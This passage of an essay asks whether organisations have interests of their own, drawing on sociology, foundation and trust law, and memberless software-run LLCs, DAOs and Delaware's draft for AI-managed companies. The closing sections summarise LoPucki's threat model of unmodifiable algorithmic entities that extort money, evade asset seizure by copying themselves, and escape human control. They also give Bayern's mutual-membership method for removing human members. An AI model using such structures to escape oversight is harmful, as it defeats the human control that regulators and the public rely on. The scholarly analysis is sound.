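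Michels, as quoted by the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki, contrasts the interests of the masses with "the interests of the bureaucracy in which the party becomes personified". These interests belong to the people in the bureaucracy, who in his account protect their income, their position and their freedom from the members' control, although the wording suggests that the party has interests of its own. Jacobin calls Michels a flawed theorist but accepts that large parties tend to fall under the control of professional functionaries, and that the party offered some of its people social mobility and relative affluence.

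### The pilot who had left the country

Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, describes a kind of goal displacement that does not depend on anyone fearing for their job. An office works reliably only if its staff follow the rules, so it encourages them to feel more strongly about the rules than the work strictly requires, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. The staff then transfer their loyalty from the office's aims to the rules themselves. They apply the rules even to cases the drafters never imagined, and the habits that make the office efficient in general make it fail in those cases.

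Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. He had applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. The naturalization bureau held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled as a member of an American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag. The bureau had a reason, since treating the expedition's base as American soil would have meant taking sides on an international question. Still, it is hard to see what the bureau or its clerks gained by refusing him. An organisation can therefore lose sight of its purpose without instead pursuing its own survival or anyone else's advantage.

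Merton also thought it "much too facile" to blame officials' resistance to change simply on vested interests. In his view, they resist partly because they take pride in their craft, as pickpockets do in mastering a difficult theft. If he is right, people may keep an organisation going out of attachment to it as well as for the salary.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) comes closer to describing an organisation that acts to save itself. The Tennessee Valley Authority was a US government agency that built dams and supplied electricity, and it promised to involve local people in its decisions. Powerful groups in the region could have made its work impossible. In Selznick's account, the most important were the agricultural colleges and their allies among the better-off farmers. The authority's leaders dealt with them by what Selznick called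 co-optation, bringing possible opponents into an organisation's decision-making to remove a threat to it.

*Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018), a reappraisal of three classic studies of organisations, explains that this kept the peace but deflected the authority from its original goals. Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. An agency that only wants to look legitimate invites outsiders onto official committees, where they share the burdens and symbols of authority but not the power. Co-optation that "results in an actual sharing of power" happens informally, because the agency's leaders can't openly admit they have given way.

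The threat was to the authority as a whole, and its leaders responded by preserving the whole, which fits the own-interest view. But they had an obvious reason to do this even if survival had no value in itself, because an agency that Congress had abolished could not build dams. Almost any unfinished aim gives people a reason to preserve the organisation that pursues it. The authority also lost part of its purpose in order to survive, so whether it was better off depends on whether its good lay in the purpose or in the survival. Hinings and colleagues draw a different lesson from Selznick, that organisations are tools which interest groups can hijack. On that reading, the interests that displaced the authority's goals were the farmers', not its own.

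### After the vaccine

Organisations whose work is finished, or has become hopeless, are more revealing, because their survival no longer serves that work. The best-known example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. It raised money through its March of Dimes appeals, paid for patients' care and funded Jonas Salk's vaccine, which trial results published in 1955 showed to be effective. The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers before its leaders had announced what they would do next. His book *The Volunteers* (1957) reported that many of them valued the foundation for more than its fight against polio and thought it could take on another problem. In 1958 the foundation announced that it would work on birth defects and arthritis. It still exists as the March of Dimes and works on the health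 of mothers and babies.

The foundation had paid staff, but its volunteers had no salaries to protect, so an explanation based only on jobs doesn't fit them well. They stood to lose companionship, standing in their town and the pleasure of having been useful. There was also a good public reason to continue, since the network could raise millions for sick children and closing it would have forced somebody to build another one. Sills therefore described the change as a succession of goals, a more favourable term than displacement.

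The Townsend movement's survival is harder to defend. During the Depression, Francis Townsend, a Californian doctor, proposed that the government pay 200 dollars a month to everyone over sixty who stopped working and spent the money within the month. Clubs across the country campaigned for the plan, but the Social Security Act of 1935 and the economic recovery removed most of the demand for it. In a 1955 study, Sheldon Messinger reported that the movement had lost more than nine-tenths of its members. Its leaders kept it going by selling vitamins and other goods, and local clubs turned to card games and socialising. Messinger concluded that the leaders' concern had shifted from the movement's mission to maintaining the organisation.

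Messinger's conclusion is about the leaders, who had spent twenty years on the cause. Some of them presumably still hoped that it would revive. Neither study shows how common such behaviour is, because sociologists who want to know how organisations cope with losing their purpose will naturally choose ones that still exist.

### How many organisations end

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Of 175 agencies that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. This seemed to confirm the popular belief that government agencies, once created, last for ever.

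Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman's comparison over-represents agencies that last, because an agency created in 1935 and abolished in 1950, for example, appears on neither of his lists. Lewis used the government's official manual to follow every agency it listed as created after 1945, apart from a few categories such as advisory bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* correctly reports 59.

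How often organisations end depends on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board, so the purpose outlived the organisation, the reverse of what happened to the polio foundation. *Organizational Demography* describes an approach that treats even a change of name, such as that of the Dutch air traffic service in 1998, as the end of one form of an organisation and the start of another. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, reports that 10.6 per cent of US trade associations disbanded over 83 years, but that 32.7 per cent disappeared if mergers, transformations and associations lost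 from the record are included. In the 33 studies of organisational mortality that Glor reviewed, the US federal government had the highest average rates, although Glor had expected private companies to disappear most often.

Many of the agencies were ended for political reasons. Lewis estimated that an agency's risk of ending in a given year was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both the White House and Congress. Outside support also matters. *Policy Networks* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. Three were abolished, and the article attributes the survival of the fourth, the National Endowment for the Arts, to its active network of supporters. Officials at all four agencies presumably wanted to keep them,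 but the Endowment had more outside supporters.

If organisations strove to survive and got better at it with practice, we would expect their risk of ending to fall as they aged. The economist Anthony Downs claimed in 1967 that this happens to government bureaus. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that the risk for American agencies does not simply decline with age, and explains this by the time politicians need to learn whether an agency is worth keeping. Among companies, age seems to make hardly any difference. *The mortality of companies*, by Hamilton, West and colleagues, found a roughly constant death rate among more than 25,000 listed North American firms between 1950 and 2009. A constant death rate counts only a little against the idea that organisations strive to survive, since they might strive equally hard at every age.

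Mergers and takeovers ended many more of these firms than liquidation did. In an agreed takeover, which the company's own board usually recommends, the buyer pays the shareholders and may absorb the company. When owners stand to gain from ending a company, its survival seems to matter little for its own sake.

### Who wants the organisation to go on?

An organisation may persist without its purpose because it has an interest of its own in surviving, or because the people who run it have an interest in their jobs, their status or one another's company. Organisations may also have no general tendency to do this, and we may notice only the ones that survived.

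Selection could mislead us about how often organisations outlive their purpose. Suppose a hundred charities complete their work in the same year. The trustees of ninety pay the bills and close them, but something keeps the other ten going, such as a devoted chairwoman, a building with a long lease or an unusually good list of donors. Thirty years later, a researcher who studies old charities will find ten that all reinvented themselves, and may well conclude that charities resist closing. Lewis suspects a similar illusion about old government agencies, because we remember the ones that still exist and forget those that don't, such as the Grain Futures Administration. The law adds to the effect, because a company stays on the register until somebody takes steps to remove it and can therefore exist for years without anybody making an effort on its behalf.

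Researchers could test for selection by listing every organisation whose work ended, including those that closed, and counting how many carried on. Lewis's list comes closest, but it starts from the creation of each agency and doesn't record when its job was done. Even a complete count would not explain why those ten charities continued.

Separating the staff's interest from the organisation's requires cases in which the two differ. Suppose a foundation's trustees could close it and every employee had a firm offer of an equally good job, with the same colleagues, at another foundation. If the staff stopped resisting closure, their interest in their jobs would explain the earlier resistance. If they went on resisting, that alone would not support the own-interest view, because they might be attached to the organisation itself, as Merton's proud officials and the polio volunteers were. The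 derivative view can explain such resistance, since an attachment is one more human interest that the organisation serves.

An organisation that carried on although nobody in it wanted it to would be stronger evidence. This is possible in principle, just as the tile company could buy a kiln that none of its directors wanted. A charity's trustees could vote separately on whether there was still a need, enough money and a good director, and the results could keep it open although each trustee privately thought it should close. Neither the staff's wishes nor the trustees' would then explain its survival, and we could reasonably say that the charity itself had decided to continue. Neither Sills nor Messinger reported such a case. Even in such a case, the charity would have decided to continue because it judged that there was still work to do, not because it aimed at survival for its own sake.

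### Foundations that closed on purpose

Some organisations have deliberately closed, contrary to what Michels would lead us to expect. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, required his fund to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948. The industrialist John M. Olin feared that later trustees would use his money for causes he opposed, so he wanted his foundation to spend everything within a generation. It closed in 2005. Atlantic Philanthropies, which Chuck Feeney created from his duty-free shopping business, gave away about eight billion dollars and closed in 2020.

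These foundations had employees, expertise and established procedures. If organisations as such aimed at survival, we would expect at least some of these foundations to have found a reason to continue. Temporary government agencies do not reliably become permanent either. Lewis's estimates imply that agencies which Congress or the president had designed to be temporary, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, faced nearly four times the yearly risk of ending that otherwise similar agencies did.

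A supporter of the own-interest view can account for these cases by tying an organisation's interests to whatever aims it has. Rosenwald's fund aimed to close, so closing was a success for it, just as continuing might be a success for a charity that aims to continue. This is consistent, but it gives up the argument from survival, because survival would then be good only for organisations that had acquired the aim of surviving. To show that an organisation had acquired that aim, we would have to rule out that the aim belonged to its staff.

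The closures are less of a problem for the explanation based on the staff's interests. Employees who joined a foundation with a fixed closing date knew their jobs would end, and the founders or trustees who could extend that date mostly did not live on the foundation's salaries. Michels's officials, by contrast, depended on the party for their living and also controlled it. We should therefore expect organisations to outlive their purpose more often where the people who decide whether to close them would lose their own living.

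A list of foundations that closed on time can't confirm this, because it leaves out any whose trustees quietly dropped the deadline. The list would have to include every foundation whose founder told it to close, whether or not it did. If those that stayed open past their deadlines were mostly the ones where salaried staff had the most say, the staff's interests would be the most likely explanation. If foundations stayed open equally often whoever was in charge, the idea that organisations seek their own survival would be worth reconsidering.

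## Foundations and purpose trusts

Julius Rosenwald could give his fund a closing date because the money was his when he gave it away. Afterwards nobody owned the fund as shareholders own a company, so nobody had an owner's reason to watch over it. The law has several ways to keep such property to its purpose. Germany and the Netherlands let a founder create a legal person that has a purpose but no members. English law has relied more on the trust, in which a trustee owns property but must use it for a beneficiary. Some places now also allow trusts that serve a purpose and need no beneficiary. All of these arrangements depend on there being somebody who can complain if the people in charge spend the money on something else. Who can complain is an imperfect clue to whose interest the law protects.

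### A German foundation from beginning to end

Germany had 26,349 foundations with legal capacity at the end of 2024, according to KPMG Law (2026). The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Vereinheitlichung des Stiftungsrechts und zur Änderung des Infektionsschutzgesetzes* (2021) took effect for foundations in July 2023 and gathered the main rules in the Civil Code. Section 80 of the code defines a foundation as a legal person without members that has assets for pursuing, on a lasting basis, a purpose set by its founder. The lighthouse foundation would go through the following stages.

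1. The founder signs a document, or writes a will, that states the foundation's name, seat and purpose and how its board will be formed. She also commits assets to it.
2. The supervisory authority of the federal state must recognise the foundation if the papers are in order, the assets seem sufficient to pursue the purpose for good, and the purpose does not endanger the common good. Until then the founder can change her mind. Afterwards the foundation can demand the promised assets from her.
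3. The foundation must keep its core assets intact and spend only what they yield, and only on the purpose. A founder may instead choose a foundation that uses up its assets over a fixed period of at least ten years.
4. A board runs the foundation and represents it in court. It must follow the founder's will as she expressed it when she set the foundation up, or failing that, what she would presumably have wanted.
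5. The authority supervises the board. As Thöm (2024), in *Germany Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024*, explains, it receives annual reports and can object to decisions that break the law or go against the founder's will. It can order the board to act, step in itself, and dismiss board members for serious breaches of duty.
6. The board may replace the purpose only if the foundation can no longer pursue it lastingly or if it endangers the common good. The authority must approve the change and can impose one if the board delays.
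7. If the purpose has become unattainable and no amendment would help, the board should dissolve the foundation, again with the authority's approval. The assets go to whomever the foundation's statutes name, or otherwise to the state treasury.

One detail of the second stage fits the formal-device view particularly well. If the founder dies before the authority recognises the foundation, the Civil Code treats the foundation as having existed before her death, so that it can inherit from her. No interest or group will existed at that earlier date for the law to recognise.

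If the board of the lighthouse foundation spends its income on a yacht, the supervisory authority can intervene. The foundation can also claim damages from the board members, but someone must first replace them because they would otherwise be responsible for bringing the claim. The founder has no such power unless she sits on one of the foundation's bodies. Thöm reports that third parties have no legal rights, so visitors to the lighthouse can write to the authority but cannot sue the board.

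A founder can give beneficiaries a claim to payments in the foundation's statutes, and any later merger with another foundation must preserve that claim. Many founders will not want to grant one. In a case in Gesetze Bayern (2024), a database of Bavarian law, a man wanted a family foundation to support several of his relatives and later generations, but specified that they should have no legal claim to any money and no right to equal treatment. Some German scholars would let people close to a foundation challenge decisions that threaten its existence, but theirs is a minority view. The jurist Hüttemann (2023) accordingly treats state supervision as indispensable in *Kein Stiftungsrecht ohne Stiftungsaufsicht* ("No foundation law without foundation supervision").

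### Whose purpose it is

The sole owner of a thriving firm can close it out of boredom, but nobody can do that to a thriving German foundation whose purpose is harmless. The board and the authority lack the power, and so does a living founder who has lost interest in the purpose. The founder can allow wider changes to the statutes, but only by defining them in the founding document. German foundation law therefore offers better evidence than company law for the view that legal persons have interests of their own. British directors promote their company's success for the benefit of its members, whereas members of a German foundation's board must have reason to believe that they are acting *zum Wohle der Stiftung*, for the good of the foundation.

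It is hard to say what this good consists of. Suppose the cliff collapses and destroys the lighthouse, leaving the foundation with several million euros and a competent board. The board may give the foundation a new purpose, which suggests that the law attaches some value to its survival. But the board must choose that purpose by asking what the founder would have wanted, which might be to maintain another lighthouse or a museum of seafaring. It may not choose whichever purpose would make the foundation largest or safest. The foundation's good is therefore the success of its founder's plan.

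Winkler, in a statement to the Bundestag on the reform, called the founder's original will the central category of foundation law. The founder determines it, the board carries it out, and the state checks the board and compels it if necessary. The will that counts is the one she had on the day she set the foundation up. If she decides at eighty that the money should go to a children's hospital, officials will enforce her old wishes against her present ones. It is therefore hard to describe the interest being protected as hers, except in the general sense that everyone benefits from being able to commit money irrevocably, which also supports foundations' rights under Article 19(3).

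The public interest plays a smaller role in foundations than the involvement of a state authority suggests. German private law allows foundations that benefit a single family, and only tax law requires public benefit, as a condition of exemption. The common good limits what a foundation may do, but within that limit officials enforce private wishes.

### The Dutch version

The Netherlands has the same kind of legal person with far less supervision. A *stichting*, or foundation, has no members and uses assets to achieve an objective stated in its articles. According to *The Netherlands Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe 2024* (Van Veen, 2024), a founder needs a notary but no state approval or minimum capital. The founder has no later powers unless the articles grant them. The articles can also let the board change the purpose. If they don't provide for amendment, only a court can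 change them, and it must depart from them as little as possible.

No authority routinely checks what a stichting (a Dutch foundation) does. The public prosecutor or an "interested party" can ask a court to dismiss a board member who neglects the job. Interested parties normally include the founder, other board members and people closely involved in the matter, such as a former board member who served at the time. Beneficiaries have no rights by law, although the articles can give them some. If a stichting set up to maintain lighthouses bought a yacht, the outcome would depend largely on whether anyone with standing found out. A stichting that has no sizeable business and no tax privileges generally does not have to publish its accounts, so a sole board member who outlived the founder could use the yacht for years without being challenged.

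The law firm Houthoff puts the number of stichtingen (Dutch foundations) at more than 200,000 and reports that most now serve business structures. A typical one holds a company's shares so that the foundation's board controls the votes while investors receive the dividends. Others serve strategic or defensive purposes in international transactions. The people who set up such an entity often want something from it now, and it is easy to say whose interest it serves. A foundation that cares for a ruin nobody visits has the same legal form, so we cannot tell from the form whether an entity has interests of its own.

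Germany and the Netherlands both require somebody to act for the foundation. In Germany the authority can appoint temporary board members in an emergency. The Dutch Chamber of Commerce dissolves a stichting if it can reach neither the directors nor the registered office for a long enough period.

### Why an English trust needs an enforcer

A trust is not a legal person. The trustee owns the property, but somebody else can take him to court if he treats it as his own. English judges concluded that a trust for a mere purpose must fail if nobody can do this.

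In *Morice v. Bishop of Durham*, a woman had left the rest of her estate to the bishop to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. The bishop did not claim the money for himself, but Sir William Grant held in 1804 that the gift failed because there must be somebody "in whose favour the court can decree performance". Lord Eldon agreed on appeal the next year, so the money went to her next of kin. *Re Astor* applied the rule in 1952 to a trust that held nearly all the shares in the company behind the *Observer* newspaper, for purposes that included good understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. The judge held the trust invalid, partly because nobody could enforce it and partly because its purposes were too vague for a court to supervise.

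Charities are the main exception. If a purpose is charitable in law, such as relieving poverty or advancing education, the Attorney General can enforce the trust on the public's behalf. The bishop's gift did not qualify because benevolence covers more than charity does. The poor people whom a charity might help cannot usually sue it, any more than visitors can sue a German foundation. So Grant's words "in whose favour" overstate what the law requires, since a public official who gains nothing from the trust can enforce it.

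A few old cases about animals and graves show that having interests was not enough to make a trust properly enforceable, because somebody also had to be able to sue. In *Re Dean* (1889), a man had left £750 a year for the upkeep of his horses and hounds. The animals plainly had interests, since they could go hungry, and the judge upheld the trust although nobody could compel the trustees to feed them. Later judges tolerated such trusts as concessions to human weakness and refused to extend them. But in *Re Denley* (1969) the court upheld a trust for a sports ground because the employees who would use it were definite people who could go to court.

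### An appointed enforcer

If the problem is only that nobody can sue, a legislature can solve it by letting the founder appoint someone who can. The Cayman Islands did this in 1997 with the Special Trusts Alternative Regime, or STAR. A STAR trust can serve people, purposes that need not be charitable, or both, and its terms provide for an enforcer. According to the law firm Mourant's *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts*, the enforcer has the same rights as a beneficiary of an ordinary trust to go to court and get information from the trustee.

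Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) explains that a STAR trust's beneficiaries, if it has any, have no standing to enforce the trust, and that only its enforcers do. One enforcer sought legal costs from a trust's own beneficiaries, whose conduct had run up large bills for the fund. Peedom (2025), in *STAR enforcer*, calls this unorthodox but thinks it reflected the enforcer's duty.

When only an enforcer can act on a breach, and the beneficiary cannot, benefit is separated from control, which theories of rights usually keep together. The right-holder is the beneficiary under the interest theory and the enforcer under the will theory. But an enforcer with a duty to enforce cannot release the trustee at will, and so lacks the full control that the will theory requires. In a trust for a pure purpose, there may be no one who fits either theory. The law still works, as a formalist would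 expect.

A STAR trust works only as well as its enforcer does. A German foundation is supervised by an official whose job does not depend on the board or the founder, whereas a STAR enforcer may be the founder's old friend or a professional who wants to be reappointed. Courts can supervise enforcers, but they cannot correct a failure that nobody brings before them. According to Chambers' *STAR Trusts*, an April 2024 ruling confirmed that an enforcer may seek the court's approval for a momentous decision.

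### The Patagonia Purpose Trust

Most American states also allow purpose trusts with an appointed enforcer, which people long used mainly for pets and cemeteries. In September 2022 Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, used one to control a large business. Chouinard (2022) explained in *Yvon Chouinard Letter* that all the voting stock, 2 per cent of the total, had gone to the Patagonia Purpose Trust, which exists to protect the company's values. The other 98 per cent, which is non-voting, had gone to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that fights the environmental crisis. The trust can approve the company's board members and changes to its charter, according to The Race to the Bottom's *Patagonia Founder Preserving Company Values, Protecting Nature, and Setting Precedent* (2022).

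Fifty by Fifty (2022), a group that promotes employee ownership, asked who could enforce the trust's purpose if its trustees lost focus. According to Fast Company Middle East, an independent "Protector" has the power to monitor and enforce it. The company also argues that the trustees have little temptation to drift, because the trust has no individual beneficiaries and can never sell its stock. Those limits remove the most obvious temptation, but trustees could still become timid, quarrel with the managers or lose interest. Most state statutes offer little guidance on how such a trust should govern a business.

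If Patagonia's managers switched to a cheaper fabric that polluted a river, the Holdfast Collective would receive more money. The Protector could object if the trustees allowed the switch, but people living by the river could not invoke the trust, nor could customers who had paid extra for the company's principles. The company's shareholders are a trust and a nonprofit, and the Earth has no vote or lawyer under this arrangement, despite the slogan "Earth is now our only shareholder".

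The interest that the trust protects is separate from the financial stake, almost all of which the Holdfast Collective holds. According to a company release reported in Fibre2Fashion's *US firm Patagonia's founder gives company away to protect the planet* (2022), the trust's task was to prevent any deviation from the founder's intent. This resembles a German foundation, except that Chouinard's family and advisers were to oversee the trust, so at first his recorded intentions were hard to tell apart from his family's present wishes. The difference will become clearer when the trustees are people who never met him.

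### A deity and its guardian

Indian courts have gone further than any statute on foundations in attributing interests, and even a will, to a legal person without members. They treat a Hindu deity, present in a consecrated image, as able to own property and to sue. The classic statement comes from a Calcutta family's dispute that reached the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for India. Mutty Lal Mullick installed an image in his house and left money for its worship when he died in 1846. His three grandsons later took yearly turns as *shebait*, the person who conducts a deity's worship and manages its property. In 1917 one of them, Pramatha, wanted to move the image to his own house for his year. Pradyumna objected, citing a deed by the grandsons' father that dedicated a hall to the deity and forbade the image's removal unless the family provided another hall at least as valuable.

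In *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*, Shaw (1925) rejected a lawyer's argument that a family's idols were its property. When pressed, the lawyer had said that the father could have thrown them into the river. Shaw held that the deity was a "juristic entity" whose interests were looked after by its guardian, the shebait, much as a manager looks after the estate of an infant heir. The father had given the deity a hall, but this did not give him control over where it lived. If a shebait properly conducting the worship thought that the idol should move, the court had to respect "the will of the idol itself, expressed through his guardian".

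Shaw then noticed that the rival shebaits had each argued for their own rights and that nobody had spoken for the deity, whose interests the result might affect. The Privy Council sent the case back so that the deity could appear through a disinterested next friend, someone a court appoints to conduct a lawsuit for a party who cannot. The women of the family, who could not be managers but had a right to take part in the worship, were to join the case too.

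Someone other than the deity's manager can therefore complain on its behalf. India's Supreme Court confirmed this in 1967, when it let a worshipper sue in a deity's name after the shebait had improperly disposed of its property. The founder's family also cannot give up the protection by agreement. Shaw approved an earlier decision in which a family too poor to continue the worship had handed their image to relatives with everyone's consent, but only because the transfer served the deity. The image's custodian had no power to destroy or degrade it.

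The comparison with an infant is the strongest support for the own-interest view among these forms, because a guardian who neglects a child wrongs the child. But a child's needs do not depend on what its guardian believes, whereas the judges worked out the deity's interests from the family's practice of worship. In its 2019 judgment on the disputed site at Ayodhya, India's Supreme Court explicitly described a deity's legal personality as a way of protecting its endower's pious purpose, which survives even if the image is destroyed. The deity therefore resembles the lighthouse foundation, except that it has a consecrated image instead of a founding document.

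Many worshippers would find that explanation inadequate because they believe the deity is a living being who receives the food and flowers. If the last worshipper dies and the shebait lets the shrine decay, a believer can hold that the shebait wrongs the deity, while an unbeliever can hold that he wrongs nobody, or only the memory of the founder. A judge can appoint a next friend and order repairs without deciding who is right.

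## Companies without owners, DAOs and companies run by AI

A German foundation has a board, an English trust has a trustee and a Hindu deity has a shebait, so people make the decisions even where nobody owns the property. Since 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a legal person can also operate without human decision-makers. His method uses the American limited liability company (LLC). An LLC needs no board of directors, and its members can arrange its affairs more or less as they like in a private contract called the operating agreement.

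### An LLC with nobody in it

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes four steps. Suppose a programmer, Ines, has written software that runs a chain of vending machines. The software takes payments, hires people online to refill the machines, and pays them when they finish.

1. Ines files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the software determines.
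3. She transfers the machines, the computer and her rights in the software to the LLC.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC still owns the machines, and the operating agreement still makes the software's output the company's decisions. If the software orders ten crates of lemonade, the LLC owes the supplier money, through much the same steps that put Smith and Co in debt to White. But the rule about whose acts count as the company's now applies to a program instead of an office manager.

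The software owns nothing and is not a legal person, so a state law that merely denies legal personhood to AI would not obviously prevent the arrangement. The software can also be simple. Bayern writes in *Business Law Beyond Business* that a dog could control an LLC if the operating agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger. The company needs some way to answer lawsuits, because a defendant who doesn't respond loses by default. Ines could put a lawyer on retainer for this before she leaves.

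### Where the statutes resist

The fourth step is the controversial one. Many states have based their LLC laws on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Under New York law, an LLC with no members also dissolves, with some exceptions, while Virginia law sets no default time limit.

Bayern replies that the 90-day rule is a default that the operating agreement can replace. The drafters of the model statute listed the rules on dissolution that members cannot change, and this one is not on the list. Ines could therefore write a much longer period into the agreement. Bayern adds that dissolution starts a winding-up, which can take years, and the company can still own property and sue until the winding-up is complete.

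Bayern has a second method in case a court insists on members. Ines sets up two LLCs, A and B, each with an operating agreement that defers to the software. She makes each company a member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each company's only member is now the other, so the 90-day rule never applies. American corporation statutes stop a subsidiary from voting the shares it holds in its parent, since directors could otherwise use those shares to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

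He also describes companies that have members but give them no power. An organiser could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any decision. Paying twenty of them a little more to always vote no would block every proposal. This is more secure than leaving Ines as the sole member, because she could then rewrite the agreement whenever she liked and keep the profits.

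### Whether a court would accept it

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has argued that courts would reject a memberless LLC. Part of his case, as Bayern reports it, is that New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that lost its last member would stop being an LLC. Bayern points out that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the statute sets out when an LLC survives without members. Virginia and the model statute even let people form an LLC before it has any members, so that lawyers can keep ready-made companies for future clients.

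Those examples prove that an LLC can lack members for a while. Bayern admits that a company waiting for its first owner differs from one that runs on its own, and a judge could reasonably treat the waiting period as an exception with a separate purpose. His argument about default rules is stronger because it relies on what the statute lets members change.

Scherer objects more broadly that the result is absurd, since law exists to order relations between human beings. Bayern answers by asking how the question would reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when it is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out that software controls the owner. It is hard to say what they have lost, and giving the house back to the seller would give him a windfall. Bayern adds that lawyers once thought one-person companies strange and unjustified too.

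This is a good argument against undoing past sales but a weaker one against closing the company. A judge could let the purchase stand and order the LLC to sell the house and wind up. Whatever money is left normally goes to the members, so somebody would have to decide who gets it instead. Bayern cites no ruling on a software-run company without members, so we can only predict whether judges would accept one.

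### LoPucki's warning

The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepts much of Bayern's legal analysis and is alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that an LLC can continue without members but thinks the pair of companies works. LoPucki also registered a Delaware corporation whose charter replaced the board of directors with an LLC, and concluded that even a corporation does not need a human manager.

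LoPucki calls a company an algorithmic entity if software makes its decisions without human participation and humans can no longer modify the software. A charity that has no members and whose directors choose their own successors is autonomous but not algorithmic, because people make its decisions.

Bayern had argued that such companies add little risk, because if one willing person lends software a company, the software can already do nearly everything an ownerless company could. LoPucki disagrees. Software without a company could extort money by encrypting files and demanding a ransom in bitcoin, but it would struggle to use the money, since buying a building, opening a bank account or suing a debtor takes a legal identity. A company provides that identity cheaply, and most American states did not ask who would own the companies they registered.

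A criminal can use a shell company in the same way, so LoPucki also has to show why removing the human controller makes matters worse. Nearly every human controller, however unscrupulous, would refuse to do some things, and can also go to prison or lose friends. If a court seizes the assets of a company run by software, a copy of the software may already be running another company in a different country.

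The argument about punishment depends on the software's goal. Fines that would stop the roof-tile company from poisoning a stream should work equally well on software that seeks profit. LoPucki accepts that one can deter such a company from using particular methods, but not from pursuing its goal. But suppose Ines had given the LLC a large sum and programmed it to harass her former employer until the money ran out. Fines would only make the money run out sooner, and no one would be left to stop the harassment.

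The same rigidity could attract philanthropists. LoPucki suggests that software might carry out a donor's instructions more reliably than charities and foundations, which often fail to do so. It could also carry out a donor's prejudiced instructions after their death, with no trustee to object.

Bayern thinks that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws if they disliked the results. LoPucki considers this nearly impossible. A company registered in one state can do business almost anywhere under its home state's company law, and states compete for the registration fees. If one state banned software-run companies, founders would register in another. Enforcing a ban would also require officials to know who controls each company, and LoPucki cited an estimate that gave a modest bill requiring such disclosure a 1 per cent chance of passing Congress. Congress did pass a disclosure law in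 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025, so the outcome was largely what LoPucki expected.

### Why most DAOs have people behind them

Ines's LLC is easy to confuse with a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation. A DAO keeps its rules and funds in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. People who hold the DAO's tokens can vote on proposals, for example to raise a fee or pay a developer, and the software counts the votes and carries out the proposals that pass. Because the token holders make the decisions, they are in practice much like members, even if nobody has registered the DAO as a company.

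Ooki DAO ran a platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. The founders' company had handed control to the token holders in 2021. A federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, accused the founders of hoping to put the platform beyond the reach of enforcement. In December 2022 a federal judge in California held that the regulator could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together for a common purpose without a corporate form. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542. The regulator had counted token holders as members of the association only if they had voted. One of its own commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this would discourage people from taking part.

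In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), another federal judge in California considered a DAO whose software pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards. A man who had lost money on its tokens sued. The judge held that he had plausibly described Lido as a general partnership, the default form in American law for people who run a business together for profit. Because partners are personally liable for the business's debts, the judge allowed claims to go ahead against three investment firms that had allegedly helped to govern the DAO. The judge did not decide whether the firms were partners.

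In both cases, looking for the people behind the organisation was a way to impose liability, as the real-entity theory once was for trade unions. The rulings give little guidance on a company like Ines's, because it has no voters.

Several states have offered DAOs a legal form that protects their token holders. Since 2018 Vermont has let an LLC use blockchain technology for its governance "in whole or in part". Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets a DAO register as an LLC, and in 2024 it added a nonprofit form that requires at least 100 members. Under the 2021 law a DAO dissolves if it has approved no proposals and taken no action for a year. This rule would dissolve an abandoned DAO, but perhaps not one whose program kept making payments after everyone stopped voting.

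### Delaware's draft for companies run by AI

AI systems can now do much of the work that Bayern imagined. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna hires the staff and decides on stock, prices and daily operations. According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought that an AI agent probably could not set up an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules.

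A Delaware committee has drafted a bill that would allow AI to manage companies but not to own them. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), in its draft of 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Its manager would be an AI agent, meaning software that pursues predetermined goals without routine human supervision, which would run the business and could bind the company. The company would also need a member, who designates the agent, can alter it, and receives the profits.

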